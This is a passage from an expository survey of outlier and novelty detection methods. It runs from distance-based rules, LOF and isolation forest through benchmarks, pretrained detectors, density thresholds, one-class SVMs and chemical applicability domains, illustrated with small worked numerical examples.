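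They tried the definition on statistics from the National Hockey League. In the 1996 data, one outlier was Chris Osgood, a goalkeeper who took one shot all season and scored, giving him a 100% scoring rate. Another outlier, Alexander Mogilny, had an unusual combination of values on five variables, though none was extreme by itself. His 10 power-play goals, for example, fell well within the range of 0 to 31.

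Both records were correct. Whether either would cause a model to predict badly depends on what the model predicts and which inputs it uses. A model that forecasts next season's goals from shooting percentage alone would be badly wrong about Osgood, while one that also uses the number of shots might not be.

### Ranking by the distance to the k-th neighbour

Finding a suitable distance $D$ took trial and error, and the method only labelled each point as an outlier or not. In 2000, Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim, in *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets*, measured the distance from each point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour instead of counting neighbours within a fixed distance. The $n$ points with the largest distances are the outliers. The analyst has to choose $k$ and $n$ instead, but gets a ranking.

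Whether the method works on the ten readings depends on $k$. With $k=1$, the readings of 50 and 52 each score only 2, because each is the other's nearest neighbour, and 12 scores 1. With $k=2$, they score 38 and 40, and nothing else scores above 1. This is another form of masking, which can hide the members of a tight group of $m$ outliers whenever $k$ is less than $m$.

The ranking also saves work. Suppose the program has found $n$ points whose $k$-th neighbours are all at least 30 away. As soon as it finds $k$ neighbours within 30 of another point, it can drop that point, since further comparisons can only bring the $k$-th neighbour closer. Ramaswamy and colleagues also group the data first, so they can rule out entire groups at once. In their tests, this was more than ten times faster than the simpler algorithms.

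Ben-Gal notes that the score does not use information about the closer neighbours. Averaging the distances to all $k$ neighbours includes that information but takes more computation.

### The local outlier factor

Both of these rules apply one standard of distance to the whole dataset. In Kriegel and colleagues' terms, they are global because they compare each point with all the data, while a local method compares it with a small part. The best-known local method is the local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues introduced in *LOF* in 2000.

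The numbers 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1.3, 10, 12, 14 and 16 form a tight group near zero and a sparse group from 10 to 16, with 1.3 in between. 1.3 looks like the outlier because it is ten times as far from the tight group as adjacent members of that group are from each other. But its second-nearest neighbour is only 1.1 away, while for the sparse points that distance is 2 or 4. Any rule that flags 1.3 for having too few neighbours within a distance $D$ therefore also flags the entire sparse group if $D$ is below 9.8. A larger $D$ can spare some of the group, but never 16. Ranking points by distance to their $k$-th nearest neighbour also puts all four sparse points above 1.3 for every $k$ up to 5.

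LOF compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. The calculation has four steps.

1. For each point $o$, find its $k$ nearest neighbours and the distance to the $k$-th, called the $k$-distance.
2. Define the reachability distance from $p$ to a neighbour $o$ as the actual distance or the $k$-distance of $o$, whichever is larger: $\text{reach}_k(p,o) = \max\{k\text{-distance}(o),\, d(p,o)\}$. This evens out small differences among points that are all very close to $o$.
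3. Average the reachability distances from $p$ to its $k$ neighbours. The local reachability density, $\text{lrd}_k(p)$, is 1 divided by that average.
4. Average the neighbours' densities and divide by the density of $p$:

$$\text{LOF}_k(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \frac{\text{lrd}_k(o)}{\text{lrd}_k(p)}$$

Here $N_k(p)$ is the set of $k$ nearest neighbours, assuming no ties for last place.

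Let $k$ be 2. The neighbours of 1.3 are 0.3 and 0.2, at distances of 1.0 and 1.1. Their 2-distances, 0.2 and 0.1, are smaller, so the reachability distances are also 1.0 and 1.1, with an average of 1.05. For 0.3, the neighbours are 0.2 and 0.1, the reachability distances are 0.1 and 0.2, and the average is 0.15. The average for 0.2 is also 0.15. So the LOF of 1.3 is (1/0.15)/(1/1.05), which is 1.05/0.15, or 7.

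The neighbours of 12 are 10 and 14. Both are 2 away, but the 2-distance of 10 is 4, so the reachability distances are 4 and 2, which average 3. The averages for 10 and 14 are also 3, so the LOF of 12 is exactly 1. Every other point except 1.3 also has an LOF of exactly 1.

Breunig and colleagues prove that points deep inside a cluster have LOF scores close to 1, whether the cluster is tight or sparse. In one test on the hockey data, Knorr and Ng had found only one outlier, the defenceman Vladimir Konstantinov. LOF also ranked him first, with a score of 2.4.

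The choice of $k$ matters even more here than before. If $k$ is 4, the fourth neighbour of each point near zero is 1.3, because its group contains only three other points. The fourth neighbour of each sparse point is also 1.3, on the other side of the gap. The LOF of 1.3 falls to 0.97, while all four sparse points score 3.3, so the results are reversed. Breunig and colleagues explain that $k$ works as a minimum cluster size, so a point can stand out from a group only if the group has more than $k$ members. They advise using at least 10, trying a range of values and keeping each point's highest score. In one of their examples, which has groups of 10, 35 and 500 points, the group of 35 becomes a group of outliers only when $k$ reaches 45. They leave it to the user to decide which result is right.

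LOF has a more basic drawback for judging predictions. Suppose the nine numbers are training inputs and a new input arrives at 11. Its neighbours are 10 and 12, and its LOF with $k=2$ is exactly 1. Yet its nearest training example is 1.0 away, the same distance as from 1.3 to 0.3. If the correct answer can change a lot over a distance of 1, the prediction at 11 is as unreliable as one at 1.3. By LOF, 11 is an inlier because data are scarce all around it, but that scarcity is not a reason to trust the prediction. The distance to the $k$-th neighbour is a cruder measure, but it does reflect the scarcity.

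### Small clusters and odd places

Clustering methods divide the data into groups and treat very small groups, including single points, as outliers. Ben-Gal lists one called partitioning around medoids, which picks a set number of data points as centres and assigns every other point to its nearest centre. It chooses the centres that minimise the total distance between points and their centres. On the nine numbers, it gives 1.3 its own group only if the analyst asks for six groups. Each of the four sparse points then has its own group too, so uneven density causes the same problem for this method as for the global rules.

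Ben-Gal cautions that clustering algorithms are designed to find good clusters and detect outliers only as a by-product. Kriegel and colleagues add that a large number of similar abnormal records will form their own cluster and be mistaken for normal data. For example, a thousand fraudulent payments from one gang might form such a cluster.

A spatial outlier is an object whose measured value differs greatly from the values at neighbouring locations. A temperature of 5 degrees is normal in a country with mountains, but unusual at a weather station in a warm valley. Location determines which stations to compare, and only their temperatures are compared. A simple test subtracts the neighbours' average from each station's reading and flags large differences.

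One bad station can then make a good neighbour look like an outlier. Suppose a station reads 20 and its four neighbours read 20, 21, 20 and 5. The neighbours' mean is 16.5, so the station appears 3.5 degrees too warm, but their median is 20, which matches its reading. Ben-Gal reports that Lu and colleagues (2003) built a median-based test, along with two that deal with outliers one at a time, to reduce these false detections.

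### Isolation forest

Unlike the methods so far, which measure distances or model what is normal, *Isolation Forest* (2008), by Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou, cuts the data up at random and counts how many cuts it takes to isolate a point. In *Isolation-based anomaly detection*, Liu, Ting and Zhou (2012) explain that this works because anomalies are "few and different", so a random cut is likely to separate them early.

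To build one tree, the program draws a random sample of the data, picks a variable at random, and picks a random cutting value between the smallest and largest values of that variable. It divides the sample there and repeats the process on each part, until every point is alone or the tree reaches a height limit. The path length $h(x)$ is the number of cuts on the way to the point $x$. Averaging over many trees gives the score

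$$s(x) = 2^{-\overline{h}(x)/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2H_{n-1} - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the sample size, $\overline{h}(x)$ is the average path length, and $H_m$ is the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$. The divisor $c(n)$ is a typical path length for a sample of that size. A point with a typical path scores 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as the path gets shorter. For samples of 256, $c(n)$ is about 10.2, so a point that takes 4 cuts on average scores 0.76 and one that takes 12 scores 0.44.

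With one variable, the average path lengths can be calculated exactly. For trees that use all nine numbers and have no height limit, the three scores compare as follows.

| Point | Distance to second-nearest | LOF, k = 2 | Average cuts | Isolation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 3.9 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 4.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 4.7 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 4.2 | 0.45 |
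| 1.3 | 1.1 | 7 | 2.7 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 3.4 | 0.52 |
| 14 | 2 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.62 |

Isolation forest ranks 16 first and 1.3 a close second. Being at the end of the range helps 16, because it needs a cut on only one side, and having a gap on both sides helps 1.3.

The method is fast because small samples are enough. Weka's *IsolationForest* uses 100 trees with 256 points each by default, however large the dataset. Small samples also break up groups of outliers. If a million records include a thousand near-identical frauds, a sample of 256 contains two or more of them only about 3% of the time, so they rarely make each other harder to detect.

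One weakness of this method is that it gives the same score to every new input above 16, the largest training value. Every cut falls between the smallest and largest training values, so these inputs end up on the same side of every cut as 16 does. Inputs of 17, 1,000 and a million would all score 0.62. By contrast, the distance to the second-nearest training point would be 3 for an input of 17 and 986 for an input of 1,000.

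### What the surveys take an outlier to be

Ben-Gal's chapter was one of several surveys from these years. In a 2004 survey, Victoria Hodge and Jim Austin treat outlier detection, novelty detection and anomaly detection as largely the same task under different names. They give more weight to what the analyst knows beforehand: nothing, examples of both normal and abnormal data, or examples of normal data only.

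In a 2009 survey, Varun Chandola, Arindam Banerjee and Vipin Kumar define anomalies as patterns that do not fit a well-defined notion of normal behaviour. They include two kinds in which no single value is strange by itself. A contextual anomaly, such as a freezing day in June, is odd only in its setting, and spatial outliers belong to this kind. A collective anomaly is a run of values that is odd only as a whole, such as a low reading that lasts too long on a heart trace. This definition requires someone to specify normal behaviour, whereas Hawkins's definition, which Knorr and Ng adopt, as do Breunig and colleagues, depends on where the data came from.

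In *There and back again* (2018), Zimek, a data miner, and Filzmoser, a statistician, are more concerned with what an outlier score means. They write that the data-mining methods began from statistical reasoning but soon lost any direct interpretation as probabilities. For example, Grubbs's limit of 2.29 for ten readings carries a 5% risk of rejecting a reading from a clean normal sample, but LOF gives no probability that would show whether a score of 7 is rare. They also review attempts to restore a statistical meaning to the scores.

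### ADBench finds no winner

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 algorithms on 57 datasets, in 98,436 experiments. Fourteen of the algorithms were unsupervised, meaning that they used no labels, including LOF, the distance to the $k$-th neighbour and isolation forest. The other sixteen learned from labelled anomalies. Each algorithm kept its default settings, trained on 70% of a dataset, anomalies included, and then scored the remaining 30%.

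No unsupervised method was statistically better than all the rest, much as Penny and Jolliffe had found with six methods. Some neural-network methods did worse than the older ones. Most of the methods designed to combine a few labels with unlabelled data beat the best unsupervised method with labels for just 1% of the anomalies.

The differences between methods became clearer when Han and colleagues controlled the kind of anomaly. They fitted a model to the normal records of each dataset and used it to generate artificial anomalies. For local anomalies, they kept the model's clusters but made the spread five times as large. LOF did best on these. For global anomalies, they drew points uniformly from a range slightly wider than the data, and the distance to the $k$-th neighbour did best. LOF did poorly on anomalies that formed their own cluster. For local and global anomalies, the right unsupervised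 method beat most methods that had labels, but a user would need to know in advance which kind to expect.

They also copied the anomalies in each dataset until there were six times as many. The median unsupervised method's AUROC fell by 16%, while the methods with labels barely changed. A method that looks for isolated points detects few anomalies when each one has five identical copies.

These results measure how well a score recovers the label "anomaly", and the meaning of that label varies. In the ten datasets that Han and colleagues made from images and text, one class counts as normal and the anomalies are a sample from the other classes. A high AUROC on these datasets means that a method can detect semantic shift. The experiments didn't involve a predictor, so they give no evidence about which inputs a predictor would get wrong.

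### Detectors trained in advance

If no method is best everywhere, someone has to choose a method and its settings, such as $k$, for each dataset, usually without any labelled outliers to check the choice. The newest detectors try to remove that choice. In *FoMo-0D*, Shen, Wen and Akoglu (2024) trained a neural network once, on artificial data only, for general outlier detection. They generated 1.6 million datasets from mixtures of up to five normal distributions, with up to 100 variables, made outliers by increasing the spread of some variables, and trained the network to distinguish outliers from inliers. For a new dataset, the network takes the training records together with the input to be judged and predicts whether that input is an outlier, with no further training and no settings to choose.

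On ADBench's 57 datasets, FoMo-0D did better than most of 26 other methods. It was significantly worse than DTE-NP, a method derived from diffusion models that in practice also relies on nearest neighbours ($p = 0.016$). It did not differ significantly from the plain $k$-th neighbour distance with $k=5$ ($p = 0.106$), although the older method had the better average rank, 9.0 against 11.9. FoMo-0D takes 7.7 milliseconds per input. On the largest dataset, the $k$-th neighbour method needed 1.4 seconds of preparation and then 0.17 milliseconds per input, so its total time would be lower after about 190 inputs scored one at a time.

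*From Zero to Hero* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces OUTFORMER, a larger successor with 45 million parameters. Its artificial training data are more varied. Some come from networks of cause and effect, and their outliers include records in which a causal link is broken or reversed. Simply mixing these data in lowered average AUROC on ADBench from 0.920 to 0.898. The average rose to 0.926 only when a program kept adjusting the mix toward the datasets from which the network was learning most.

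Ding and colleagues also assembled two new collections, bringing the total to about 1,500 datasets. The table gives each method's average AUROC rank out of twelve (lower is better) and the $p$-value for its difference from OUTFORMER. TabPFN-OD is a general-purpose pretrained model for tables that Ding and colleagues adapted to score outliers.

| Method | Rank on ADBench | p | Rank on all datasets | p |
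|---|---|---|---|---|
| OUTFORMER | 4.02 | | 5.06 | |
| TabPFN-OD | 4.74 | 0.12 | 5.39 | 0.21 |
| k-th neighbour distance | 5.05 | 0.06 | 5.41 | 0.09 |
| DTE-NP | 5.12 | 0.06 | 5.04 | 0.63 |
| FoMo-0D | 6.00 | 0.01 | 6.45 | below 0.01 |
| LOF | 6.04 | below 0.01 | 6.17 | below 0.01 |
| Isolation forest | 8.46 | below 0.01 | 6.57 | below 0.01 |

On ADBench, OUTFORMER's lead over the three closest methods is not significant by the paper's own 5% standard, although the text says that it significantly outperforms every other method. On all the datasets together, it ties with the same three. It does significantly beat every method on another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to how many of the top-ranked points are outliers. So in 2026 the best pretrained detector is a real improvement by some measures, but by AUROC it is roughly level with a method from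 2000 that can be written in a few lines of code.

Both pretrained detectors were tested with training sets that contained only inliers. This is easier than ADBench's original task, in which the anomalies were mixed into the training data, and it assumes that somebody has already removed them.

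## 1993 to 2007: testing new inputs against a fixed training set

Most of the older methods compared a suspicious point with data that included it. Someone who has already trained a predictor has a fixed training set and needs to know whether a new input is like the examples in it.

Testing against a fixed training set avoids some earlier difficulties, including masking. If the eight ordinary readings from the earlier ten are the training set, their mean is 10.25 and their standard deviation is 1.04, so 50 and 52 are 38 and 40 standard deviations above the mean. The cut-off also no longer has to change with the number of inputs in a batch.

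Testing new inputs against a fixed training set requires that the set contain only normal examples and cover everything normal. Collecting such a set can still be easier than collecting abnormal examples. Hodge and Austin (2004), in *A survey of outlier detection methodologies*, point out how expensive it would be to sabotage an aircraft engine just to record how a faulty one runs.

### Bishop's oil pipelines

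Operators of pipelines that carry a mixture of oil, water and gas want to measure the flow without putting an instrument inside the pipe. *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995) applies neural networks to this problem. Gamma rays pass through the pipe along several paths, and a network trained on labelled examples estimates the fraction of oil from how much of the radiation the mixture absorbs.

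Christopher Bishop thought that industry was slow to adopt neural networks because nobody could show that they would stay reliable in routine use. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), first presented at a conference in 1993, he identified novel inputs as an important potential source of error and asked how an input's novelty relates to the reliability of the network's output.

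His argument starts from the error that training minimises. Let $t$ be the true oil fraction, $y(x)$ the network's estimate for the measurements $x$, and $\langle t \mid x\rangle$ the average true fraction among all flows that give those measurements. With unlimited data, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$E = \int \big(y(x)-\langle t\mid x\rangle\big)^2\,p(x)\,dx + \int \big(\langle t^2\mid x\rangle-\langle t\mid x\rangle^2\big)\,p(x)\,dx$$

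This follows from writing $y-t$ as $(y-\langle t\mid x\rangle)+(\langle t\mid x\rangle-t)$ and squaring the sum. The cross term averages to zero at every $x$. The second integral is the scatter of the true fraction around its average, which no network can reduce, so training can reduce only the first integral.

In that first integral, $p(x)$ multiplies the squared error, so errors at rare inputs add little to the total. Suppose 99% of the training flows are of one kind and 1% are of another. An error of 10 percentage points on the rare kind adds 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the total, about the same as an error of 1 point on the common kind. Where $p(x)$ is zero, the network's output has no effect on the total.

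Sampling noise is a second reason to expect larger errors. If a predictor in effect averages the $k$ training examples near $x$, the noise in that average is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. Since $k$ is roughly proportional to $p(x)$, a hundredfold drop in density makes the noise about ten times larger.

Both arguments show that the training data did little to make a prediction in a sparse region right, but not that the prediction is wrong. If the oil fraction is a straight-line function of the absorption, a straight line fitted to common flows will also work on rare ones. Predictions can also be bad in a dense region if flows with very different amounts of oil produce the same measurements, which makes the second integral large there.

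Bishop needed an estimate of $p(x)$ to use any of this. According to Hodge and Austin, he paired the network with a Parzen window estimate, which puts a small normal distribution around each training input and averages them. For $n$ training inputs with $d$ variables and a chosen width $s$, it is

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}s^d}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

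The rule flags an input when the logarithm of this density falls below a threshold. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits Bishop as the first to propose such a rule for detecting OOD inputs. He demonstrated it on the pipeline problem. The rule does not use the network's output, so it would flag the same inputs for a good network and a useless one trained on the same data.

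### Why the classifier's own confidence is not enough

Bishop (1996), in *Neural Networks*, describes a rule that classifies $x$ only if the largest of the class probabilities $P(C_k \mid x)$ reaches a threshold, and otherwise passes $x$ to a human expert. This catches inputs in the region where two classes overlap, but not inputs that are far from both.

Suppose one variable separates two equally common classes, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one around 0 and the other around 4. By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds in favour of the second class are

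$$\ln\frac{p(x\mid C_2)}{p(x\mid C_1)} = \frac{x^2-(x-4)^2}{2} = 4x-8$$

At 2 the odds are even, and the rule rejects the input. At 40 the log-odds are 152, so the classifier gives the second class a probability of practically 1, although 40 is 36 standard deviations from the centre of that class. The class probabilities compare the classes with each other and don't measure whether either is plausible. The density $p(40)$ is practically zero, which indicates that neither is.

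Padhraic Smyth encountered the same problem at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where a neural network monitored the large antennas that track spacecraft. The network classified every four seconds of sensor data as normal operation or one of three common faults. An antenna can also fail in thousands of other ways. Each is very unlikely, but one of them will probably happen eventually, and the network would then have to assign the data to one of its four existing classes.

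Smyth, in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, added a fifth state called "unknown". Let $u$ be the unknown state and $K$ the event that the antenna is in one of the known ones. Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(u\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid u)\,P(u)}{p(x\mid u)\,P(u)+p(x\mid K)\,P(K)}$$

The network still divides the remaining probability among the known states. The density $p(x\mid K)$ comes from a model fitted to all the training data. The density $p(x\mid u)$ describes data from faults that nobody has seen. Smyth made it flat over a bounded range, but admitted that choosing it is "basically ill-posed".

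If $p(x\mid u)$ is flat, the rule is a density threshold. In the blood test, ordinary readings average 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose readings from unknown conditions are spread evenly over a range that includes the ordinary readings. The rule then labels a reading unknown when an unknown condition is the more probable explanation.

| Range for unknown conditions | Prior chance of an unknown condition | Flag readings beyond |
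|---|---|---|
| 300 units wide | 1% | 100 ± 37.6 |
| 300 units wide | 10% | 100 ± 30.6 |
| 3,000 units wide | 1% | 100 ± 43.3 |

So the threshold depends on two assumptions about data that nobody has. If unknown conditions might cover a wider range, a reading must be more unusual before the rule flags it. Choosing a density threshold directly avoids stating these assumptions, but Smyth objects that this is just as problematic. In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, Roberts and Tarassenko tried to reduce the need for this choice. Their program adds a new normal distribution to its model whenever a training example is too far from the existing distributions, then uses the same limit to judge new inputs.

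Smyth tested the monitor on a 34-metre antenna at Goldstone, California, by introducing two known faults for 15 minutes each. Between the eighth and tenth minutes, before either fault, the system reported an unknown state. The raw sensor data, inspected after this apparent false alarm, showed large disturbances of unknown origin. A version without the density model also detected an abnormality at that point but classified it as one of the known faults. Smyth also removed various known faults from the training data and then presented them to the system as new, and it classified all of them as unknown.

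These unknown states are a case of semantic shift, so a correct flag meant that the ordinary classifier was wrong. Novelty was much more closely linked to error here than it was for the oil fraction. Smyth's team also made the density model's task easier by giving it only two of the twelve inputs, the two they judged most sensitive to changes in the system. They did this partly because densities are hard to estimate with many variables. The model would have missed a fault that affected only the other ten inputs.

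### Drawing a boundary without estimating a density

A detector with a fixed threshold only has to determine which side of a boundary an input is on, which takes less work than estimating the density everywhere. Around 1999, two groups adapted the support vector machine, a popular classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, to problems with only one class.

The one-class support vector machine, from Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000), in *Support vector method for novelty detection*, maps each input $x$ to a point $\Phi(x)$ in another space and looks for a plane that separates most of the training data from the origin. Its optimisation problem is

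$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\rho}\;\; \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i-\rho \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\Phi(x_i)\ge\rho-\xi_i,\;\; \xi_i\ge 0$$

The vector $w$ sets the direction of the plane, and $\rho/\lVert w\rVert$ is its distance from the origin. Each $\xi_i$ measures how far the training point $x_i$ falls short of the plane, so the sum penalizes points on the wrong side. A new input is an outlier if $w\cdot\Phi(x)<\rho$.

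The program never has to compute $\Phi$. It only needs the product $\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(x')$, which a function called a kernel supplies, usually $k(x,x')=\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2s^2)$. At the solution, the score of a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points:

$$w\cdot\Phi(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x),\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le\frac{1}{\nu n},\qquad \sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i=1$$

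Every training point outside the boundary has the largest possible weight, $1/(\nu n)$. The weights sum to 1, so at most $\nu n$ points can be outside. At least $\nu n$ points must have nonzero weight for the sum to reach 1, and the points with nonzero weight are the support vectors. With 1,000 training points and $\nu = 0.05$, the largest possible weight is 0.02, so at most 50 points are outside and at least 50 are support vectors. Under mild conditions, the share of points outside and the share that are support vectors both approach $\nu$ as the training set grows.

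If $\nu$ is 1, every weight is $1/n$, and with the usual kernel the score equals Bishop's Parzen estimate up to a constant factor. With smaller values of $\nu$, the program can skip most of the training points, so it scores new inputs faster.

Setting $\nu$ to 0.05 allows the program to leave up to 5% of the training data outside the boundary, whether or not any of those points are abnormal. The value is not an estimate of how many outliers there are, and it can't be used to predict what share of novel inputs the boundary will catch.

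David Tax and Robert Duin used a sphere instead of a plane. Their support vector data description finds a centre $a$ and radius $R$ by solving

$$\min_{R,\,a,\,\xi}\;\; R^2+C\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x_i-a\rVert^2\le R^2+\xi_i,\;\;\xi_i\ge0$$

A new input is an outlier if it lies outside the sphere. The constant $C$ corresponds to $1/(\nu n)$. The sphere, like the plane, is usually drawn in the space that a kernel defines, and with the kernel above the two methods give the same boundary.

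The ten readings show how much the kernel matters. If $\nu$ is 0.25, $C$ is 0.4 and at most two readings can be outside the sphere. Without a kernel, the best sphere is the interval from 9 to 50, which leaves only 52 outside. Leaving out 50 as well would add a penalty that grows with the square of its distance from the centre. The centre is 29.5, where there are no readings, but a new reading of 30 still counts as an inlier.

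With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the score at 30 drops to almost zero, so the detector rejects it. But 50 and 52 now sit exactly on the boundary and count as inliers, as do the other eight readings. If the training set holds only the eight ordinary readings, even the simple interval works, because it can run from 9 to 12 and reject both 50 and 52. The methods are much better at comparing new inputs with clean data than at finding outliers in the training set.

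### The applicability domain

Chemists faced the same question when predicting toxicity. Testing a chemical is slow, costs money and often kills animals, so regulators are interested in models that predict toxicity from molecular structure. These models are called quantitative structure–activity relationships, or QSARs. They take a list of numbers called descriptors, such as a molecule's weight or how readily it dissolves in fat, and return a number or a class. A model fitted to simple alcohols may make very poor predictions for pesticides.

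In 2004 the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, agreed on five principles for judging whether a QSAR is fit for regulatory use. The third is that the model should have "a defined domain of applicability". The other four are a defined quantity to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, suitable measures of fit and predictive power, and a mechanistic explanation where possible. Under the European Union's REACH regulation of 2006, a company can submit a QSAR prediction instead of a test result only if, among other conditions, the substance falls within the model's applicability domain.

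The rule therefore gives legal weight to what is effectively an inlier test. But the OECD did not prescribe how to draw the boundary, and its 2007 guidance describes several methods that can classify the same molecule differently.

The simplest is a bounding box, which accepts a molecule if each of its descriptors falls between the smallest and largest values in the training set. Because the box checks each descriptor separately, it would accept the patient whose two blood readings were 1.5 and −1.5, although those readings almost never differ so much. With many descriptors, the box also rejects too many ordinary molecules. If a new molecule comes from the same distribution as the $n$ training molecules, the chance that a given continuous descriptor falls within the training range is $(n-1)/(n+1)$. With 100 training molecules and 50 independent descriptors, the chance of passing on all of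 them is $(99/101)^{50}$, or 37%, so the box would reject nearly two thirds of such molecules.

### Leverage and its warning value

Leverage comes from linear regression, where it measures how much an observation's position lets it pull on the fitted line. Let $X$ be a table with one row for each training molecule, containing a 1 followed by its descriptors, and let $x$ be the same list for a new molecule. Its leverage is

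$$h = x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x$$

If the model has $p$ descriptors, the leverages of the $n$ training molecules average $(p+1)/n$. The usual warning value, $h^*$, is three times that average.

Suppose a model has one descriptor, log P, which measures how much a molecule prefers oily liquids to water. Ten of the training molecules have a log P of 1 and ten have a log P of 3. The mean is 2, and the squared deviations from it add up to 20. With one descriptor, the formula becomes

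$$h = \frac1n+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2} = 0.05+\frac{(x-2)^2}{20}$$

and the warning value is 3 × 2/20 = 0.3. A molecule with a log P of 4 has a leverage of 0.25, so it is within the domain. One with a log P of 5 has a leverage of 0.5 and is outside.

When the mean and covariance come from the training set, leverage is related to the Mahalanobis distance $D$ by $h = 1/n + D^2/(n-1)$. Unlike most outlier scores, leverage is also directly related to prediction error. If the true relationship is linear and the measurements have noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the typical error in predicting a new measurement is $\sigma\sqrt{1+h}$.

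If the linear model is right, prediction error rises only slightly with leverage. At the warning value of 0.3, the typical error is 14% larger than $\sigma$, and at 0.5 it is 22% larger. The main danger is that the relationship may stop being linear beyond the training data. Leverage can't detect this because its formula doesn't include the measured activities.

The table compares leverage with three other ways of judging new molecules against the same twenty. The density is a Parzen estimate with a width of 0.3, divided by its highest value.

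| Log P of new molecule | Inside the box (1 to 3)? | Leverage (warning at 0.3) | Distance to nearest training molecule | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | 0.05 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 3.2 | no | 0.12 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 4 | no | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 5 | no | 0.50 | 2 | practically 0 |

A molecule with a log P of 2 has the lowest possible leverage because it is at the mean, but no training molecule is near it. The box has the opposite problem at 3.2, where it excludes a molecule that is very close to ten training molecules. A company could choose any of these as its model's domain and satisfy the principle.

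### Does similarity to the training set track accuracy?

Chemists often measure closeness by structure instead of by descriptors like log P. A common measure, the Tanimoto coefficient, is the number of small structural fragments that two molecules share divided by the number found in either. If one molecule has 40 fragments, the other has 50, and they share 30, the coefficient is 30/(40 + 50 − 30), or 0.5. It is 1 if the molecules have identical lists of fragments and 0 if they share none.

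Robert Sheridan and three colleagues at the drug company Merck tested whether any such measure indicates how accurate a prediction will be. They took 20 of the company's own sets of activity measurements, repeatedly held some molecules back, trained models on the rest, and compared the errors with several candidate measures. They gave their finding as the title of their 2004 paper, *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator for Prediction Accuracy in QSAR*.

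The two useful measures were the similarity to the nearest training molecule and the number of training molecules above a chosen similarity. Prediction errors were smallest for the molecules with the closest match or the most neighbours. This result did not depend on the type of model, and it held even when the similarity measure used different descriptors from the model.

This is much better evidence than a high AUROC for spotting foreign molecules, because it compares the score with the errors themselves, but it only describes averages over many molecules. The trend was weaker for many of the more varied training sets and tended to be stronger where similar structures had similar activities, which makes sense because a near neighbour is only informative if activity changes gradually between neighbours. A close match in the training set can be badly misleading near an activity cliff, which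 is a pair of very similar molecules with very different activities.

Sheridan returned to the question in 2012 with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Similarity worked much better when combined with the predicted activity and the amount of disagreement among the trees. Unlike similarity, both of these depend on the predictor.

In *Molecular deep learning at the edge of chemical space* (2025), van Tilborg, Rossen and Grisoni studied the same link with neural networks. They trained networks to predict a molecule's activity and reconstruct its structure, and treated poor reconstruction as a sign that the molecule was unfamiliar. Across more than 30 sets of activity data, the reconstruction score tracked how well the classifier performed. They then used the score to choose molecules for laboratory tests against two proteins, and found seven active compounds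 that had limited similarity to the training molecules. The idea that unfamiliar molecules are harder to predict has held up, but low similarity to the nearest training molecule is a poor reason to rule a molecule out.

### The convex hull

Many people would describe a good domain as the region where a model interpolates, and would expect trouble where it extrapolates. The convex hull makes this precise. An input $x$ is inside the hull of the training set if it is a weighted average of training inputs:

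$$x=\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i x_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i=1$$

A standard linear program can check whether such weights exist without constructing the hull, so it avoids the computation that limited peeling to a few variables. Unlike the box, the hull accounts for combinations of variables.

With many variables, almost no new input falls inside the convex hull of the training set. For example, with 100 independent variables, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a new input is typically about 10 from the centre. If the training inputs are projected onto the line from the centre through the new input, their positions along it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so even the largest of a million is usually only about 4.9. A flat boundary perpendicular to the line, 6 from the centre, would then have every training input on one side and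 the new input on the other, so the new input is outside the hull.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun made this argument in general in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021). They cited a theorem by Bárány and Füredi for points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point is almost certainly outside the training set's convex hull if the set has fewer than about $2^{d/2}/d$ points, and almost certainly inside if it has more. For 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. They also found that, in standard image collections, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell toward zero as the number of dimensions increased.

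Yet image classifiers get most of those test images right. An outlier test based on the hull would flag nearly every input, including those from the training distribution. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that interpolation in this sense is a poor guide to whether a model will generalise. The size of the hull problem depends on how many dimensions the data bend through. Images may have only a few real degrees of freedom, but a curved surface with few degrees of freedom can still bend through many dimensions, so having far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels does not necessarily make the problem smaller.

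### Gaps inside the training data

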